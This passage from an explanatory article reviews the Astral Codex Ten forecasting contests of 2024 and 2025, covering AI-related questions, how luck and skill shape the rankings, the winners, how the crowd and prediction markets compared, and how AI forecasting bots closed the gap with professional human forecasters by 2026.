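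Two of the AI questions needed detailed criteria to define what would count. The first was whether the US would enact an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026. Under the criteria quoted on Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, the statute or order must place at least one new requirement on a private company that develops or deploys AI, such as safety evaluations or incident reporting. The reason for the requirement must be a model's general capabilities. Rules for a particular application don't count, and neither do rules on privacy, copyright or federal procurement.

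In May 2026, after news that the White House was studying an order to vet new AI models before release, an apparently automated trader on Manifold raised its estimate from 12% to 45%. By mid-year, the Community Prediction on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was 21%, and the page listed a "watered down" executive order among the reasons for a lower forecast. That makes sense under the question's criteria, because an order that only asks companies to cooperate doesn't impose a requirement.

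The second was whether an AI-created song would reach the top 20 of the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart. A reader who had seen only the headline gave estimates from 5% to 80%, depending on whether this included a song that people composed and an AI sang, or one that used a few AI-generated loops. Someone then explained that the criteria were on the question's page. In mid-2026 the Community Prediction was 26%, according to Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*.

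### What a few yes-or-no questions can measure

Of the AI questions known from the 2024 and 2025 contests, only the Codeforces question both tested what AI could do and produced an outcome. The others depended on what a company chose to publish, whether one man kept his job, what a legislator introduced, and whom a podcaster invited. Forecasting these well mostly takes skill at judging people and institutions.

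Even the Codeforces result is weak evidence of who understood the technology. One person might have entered 10% because they expected AI to stall, and another because they expected it to improve enormously but still fall short. Both would have received the same score, though the second would have been much closer to the truth about o3. Their scores would have differed on a question about the highest AI rating at the end of the year.

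Luck is also a big problem with so few questions. Suppose four independent events each have a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who correctly says 70% every time will beat one who says 60% only if at least three of them happen. The chance of that is about 65%, so the worse forecaster wins about a third of the time.

The 2024 scores depend just as heavily on a single outcome. On the three AI questions they both answered, Mowshowitz's blind forecasts have a Brier score of 0.16 and those of Entropic Thoughts 0.17, which is practically a tie. If Sutskever had not resigned, Mowshowitz would have won clearly, with 0.10 against an unchanged 0.17 for Entropic Thoughts.

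The one-year limit is another difficulty, because the probability that something will happen before December 31 tends to fall as the months pass without it. One commenter who reviewed the 2025 questions thought many of the crowd's forecasts amounted to a straight line from the base rate (how often such things usually happen) down to zero. The January snapshot avoids rewarding people for following that line, but it also means we can't tell from the contest who first noticed that AI was moving faster than expected.

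The contests also score predictions only on questions somebody thought to ask. Another reader suggested a separate contest in which people would write 250 words predicting something that would be a very big deal in 2025 and that none of the regular questions covered. The reader accepted that such forecasts are hard to score fairly, so they proposed that Alexander pick the winner.

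## Who won, and how the crowd and the bots did

Peter Wildeford won the 2025 contest, which had 2,975 participants. He is a leader at the research organization Rethink Priorities and at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. When Alexander announced the result on Astral Codex Ten, he said he often relied on Wildeford's blog for his own opinions on geopolitics. The next four places went to mAd-topo, Haiku, PlankFlank and Andrew Clough, none of whom Alexander knew. About a week later, in *Open Thread 420*, he identified Haiku as Nathan Metzger, a test automation developer who took up forecasting in mid-2023 and now occasionally does it professionally. Alexander did not report how any of the five made their forecasts.

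For the 2024 contest, he gave a little more detail about methods but less about rankings. In a February 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, he named the three winners who had answered his email but did not give their ranks. ErrorMargin, a quantitative trader, had only dabbled in forecasting before. He worked on the 2024 questions with a friend and put much more effort into explicit models. Lasse Schettlinger was studying quantitative economics in Germany and supporting himself as a croupier. J worked on equity options in London and reviewed the contest on his blog.

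The 2024 contest had five prizes, so this list probably leaves out two people. The site leaderboard uses a different ranking, so the order of the top five is unclear.

### Skill and luck

Wildeford had done well before. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* lists him 20th of 508 in 2022. In 2023 he came 65th of about 3,300 in Blind Mode and 12th of about 460 in Full Mode. Alexander did not give his place for 2024. If places were random, a given entrant would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance of finishing in the top 4% in three separate years. With 508 entrants in 2022, the chance that luck alone would give any of them such a record was at most about 3%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also lists Wildeford 14th of 421 in a separate contest about AI progress in 2025. He is clearly much better than a typical entrant, though this doesn't prove he was the best of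 the 2,975.

Ezra Karger has a similar record. He came seventh in 2022, and when Alexander first announced the 2023 results on Astral Codex Ten, he was fifth out of 4,215 participants.

Most top finishers don't stay at the top. Five of the 15 highest scorers of 2022 entered again in 2023, and on average they finished in the 88th percentile. Alexander concluded that most winners are around the 90th percentile in skill and that luck accounts for the rest. This may slightly underestimate their skill, because bad luck lowers the rank of someone near the top more than good luck can raise it. The sample is also very small, and it includes only people who chose to return.

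Superforecasters also did well, but not well enough to win prizes reliably. The median superforecaster beat 84% of the other entrants in 2022, when 12 superforecasters took part, and finished in the 70th percentile in 2023, when 56 did.

With so few questions, even a perfect forecaster's score depends a lot on chance. Suppose a contest has 32 independent questions, each about an event with a true probability of 30%, and the forecaster enters 30% every time. The Brier score is 0.49 when an event happens and 0.09 when it doesn't, so the expected score is

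0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21

The standard deviation, or how far results typically fall from the average, is about 0.18 for one question. Dividing by the square root of 32 gives about 0.03 for the whole contest, so a perfect forecaster could easily score 0.18 one year and 0.24 the next.

Everyone in a contest answers the same questions, however, so rivals share much of this luck. Someone who enters 40% every time scores 0.01 worse on average than the perfect forecaster, and the standard deviation of the gap is about 0.016, half as large as before. They still beat the perfect forecaster 23% of the time, whenever 12 or more of the 32 events happen. In a field of thousands, some people who are off by ten points will beat the best forecaster.

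Entropic Thoughts reports large swings of this kind in its writer's own results. He finished 138th in the 2024 contest and 218th in the 2025 contest, according to the tables he used, both times in the top 7%. But in quarterly tournaments he went from second of 838 in late 2023 to 552nd of 709 in early 2024, and then to 17th of 1,002. It's unlikely that his judgment collapsed and recovered within six months.

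Some entrants have deliberately taken risks to improve their chance of a very high finish. Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon who won in 2022, said he had tried to maximize his chance of coming first rather than the accuracy of each answer. He thought other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also upset inflation and asset prices. So he entered higher numbers on several related questions than he would have given for each alone. He thought he would have done much worse than average if Russia hadn't invaded. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, also deliberately made his forecasts overconfident because he cared only about finishing very high.

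### Winners who worry about AI

Metzger spends much of his free time on PauseAI, a movement that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI systems. He is a board member of PauseAI US and says he is trying to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Alexander remarked that it seemed "potentially bad" that so many contest winners worry professionally about AI killing humanity, and he hoped it was a coincidence.

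It could well be. The remark fits two of the top five in 2025, and Metzger is a volunteer rather than a professional. Alexander did not give the occupations of the other three, and he did not describe any of the three 2024 winners as working on AI risk. The 2023 winners he described included a surgeon, an appellate lawyer, a psychologist and a real estate developer.

The contest also draws its entrants from the readers of a blog whose author belongs to a movement concerned about AI risk, and many people in that movement practice forecasting. Nobody has published the share of entrants who work on AI risk. If 20% of the strongest entrants did, chance alone would put at least two of them in the top five about a quarter of the time.

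Even if people who worry about AI win more often, that is only weak evidence that they are right about extinction, because the contest asks about events within a year. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander wrote that there was less data on how superforecasters handle long-term and "truly weird" events. He also noted that AI experts, including many safety advocates, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. That record is more relevant to the experts' views on AI than a high place in a contest about inflation and foreign policy.

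### The crowd was hard to beat

Averaging a crowd's forecasts always gives a Brier score at least as good as the members' average score, and the more they disagree, the larger the gain. For example, if one person gives an event a 40% chance, another gives it 80%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. The average of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16. The crowd can still do worse than its best member, as it does here, where the second person's score is much better than the average forecast's.

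In practice, few members of a crowd beat its average forecast. The average of all 508 entrants' forecasts reached the 84th percentile in 2022, and the equivalent average reached the 95th in 2023. The average of the 12 superforecasters' forecasts reached the 97th in 2022. Metaculus, which then gave more weight to people with better records, reached the 99.5th in 2023. Alexander thought most people who outperformed Metaculus had been lucky and would do worse the next year.

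He did not publish a similar comparison with the 2024 or 2025 winners, but Entropic Thoughts compared its author with the crowd in 2025. On the 32 yes-or-no questions that had a definite outcome, the author's Brier score was 0.21 and the community aggregate's was 0.17. His forecast was closer to the outcome on 13 questions. If he and the crowd had been equally likely to be closer on each question, he would have been closer on 13 or fewer about one time in five, so the count alone is weak evidence that the crowd was better.

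The scores are somewhat stronger evidence, but a few questions could account for much of the gap. Over 32 questions, a gap of 0.04 adds up to about 1.3 points. Suppose he had entered 20% on a question where the crowd was at 55%. He would have lost 0.44 points to the crowd if the event happened and gained 0.26 if it didn't. If one such question had gone the other way, the overall gap would have fallen from 0.04 to about 0.02.

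He also beat the crowd by a wide margin on three questions. One asked whether Google, Meta, Amazon, Tesla or X would accept cryptocurrency. He reasoned that even if 5% of the 100 largest technology companies started accepting it, the chance that any of those five would be among them was only 23%. By the same reasoning, the crowd's forecast implied that nearly one in five large technology companies would start accepting it within a year.

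The figures he published in mid-2024 are estimates, because only five of that year's 36 questions had resolved. He treated the Community Prediction at the time as the true probability of each event and calculated each forecaster's expected score. This gave 0.176 for him, 0.167 for the crowd as it stood at the deadline and 0.183 for Mowshowitz's blind forecasts, according to Entropic Thoughts. The method probably favors the crowd, because it scores the January crowd's forecasts against those of a later crowd. His final score was 0.21, about one standard deviation worse than he had expected if the chance variation was similar to that in the example above. He did not give final scores for the other two.

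### Two comparisons with markets

Alexander believed that Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, usually did worse than Metaculus. He hoped to test this in a fair comparison for the 2025 contest, but wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they "never got around to making it work" amid the excitement of the 2024 election and federal pressure on Polymarket's founder.

The earlier contests gave mixed evidence about prediction markets. In 2022, the markets reached the 99.5th percentile, but traders could do as much research as they liked, while entrants had five minutes per question. In 2023, Manifold reached only the 89th percentile. Alexander was surprised that this was worse than the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen entrants, about the number of people who traded in each market.

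Manifold had grown since then, and one user who thought it might have caught up opened a market there on whether it would outperform Metaculus in the 2024 contest. The user promised to settle the market by Alexander's analysis or, if there was none, by the next best one. At one point traders gave Manifold an 18% chance. No published analysis seems to have settled the question.

### Two bots near the top in 2025

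GreeneiBot2 finished ninth in the 2025 contest, and metac-o1+asknews finished 11th. Alexander said the participants were mostly human but did not say how many bots had entered. Metaculus's bot tournament in early 2025 had 45. If 40 had entered the ACX contest and places were random, the chance of two or more finishing in the top eleven would have been only about 1%, so the bots were almost certainly better than the average reader.

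The second bot appears to be metac-o1, one of the simple bots Metaculus builds to compare language models. Wilson and Bash described how it worked in early 2025. A service called AskNews supplied recent news, and o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, received a summary along with the question's background and criteria. The prompt told the model to work through four things before giving a probability:

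- how much time was left
- what would happen if nothing changed
- a scenario that would lead to a No
- a scenario that would lead to a Yes

Metac-o1's prompt included a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. The bot made five forecasts for each question and submitted a combination of them.

GreeneiBot2 came from an outside competitor, whom Alexander had to ask to get in touch. It had already finished third among the bots in the last quarter of 2024, according to Metaculus.

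In a comparison Metaculus ran in early 2025, ten Pro Forecasters clearly beat a team of the best bots. If the Pros and bots had competed individually, the Pros would have taken the first ten places and metac-o1 would have come 11th. It is much easier for a bot to place highly in the ACX contests, which are open to thousands of blog readers, than against ten professionals. Many readers also skip questions and earn no points on them, while a bot can easily answer everything.

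Another open tournament, the Fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, shows how much this matters. One of Metaculus's bots came 23rd of 539, in the top 5%. But it was also 23rd of the 42 forecasters who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), so it was slightly below the middle of those who had competed seriously. GreeneiBot2's ninth place in the ACX contest is a better result, probably due to both skill and luck.

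The types of questions differed too. The bots did worst against the Pros on multiple-choice questions, trailing by an average of 37.5 points. On yes-or-no questions, which made up nearly all of the 2024 ACX contest and most of the 2025 one, they trailed by 9.8 points. That is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 50% chance and a 55% chance.

### Bots and professionals by late 2026

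When Alexander announced the 2025 winners, he mentioned research suggesting that bots would overtake people in late 2026. Metaculus has tracked the gap by having its Pros and leading bots answer the same questions. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
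| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not in the summary; p = 0.935 |

The figures up to spring come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest figure comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. By summer, the difference was far too small to distinguish from chance. Human pros still took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

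The bot team in that comparison was the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so averaging didn't make up for including many weak forecasters. Choosing the crowd's members well helps, as it did with the superforecasters in 2022.

Other results from 2026 also suggest that the two groups are close. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, announced that AI had probably drawn level with superforecasters on it (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). A bot made by the company Preseen came third in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, behind two people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the standings were public. Preseen's own bot had dropped to around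 40th by July, so bots' rankings vary from one tournament to the next, as people's do.

Alexander became more confident in the bots over the year. In July he thought the best people and the best bots were too close to separate, with bots perhaps very slightly ahead in finance and people very slightly ahead elsewhere. By November, he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The Metaculus comparison supports "equal" but not "beat", since the Pros were still very slightly ahead. He was mainly describing specialized systems, and he put general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind.

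He made an exception for questions about AI itself, where both the best people and the best bots had underestimated the speed of progress year after year. His example was a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Problems in mathematics by the end of the year.
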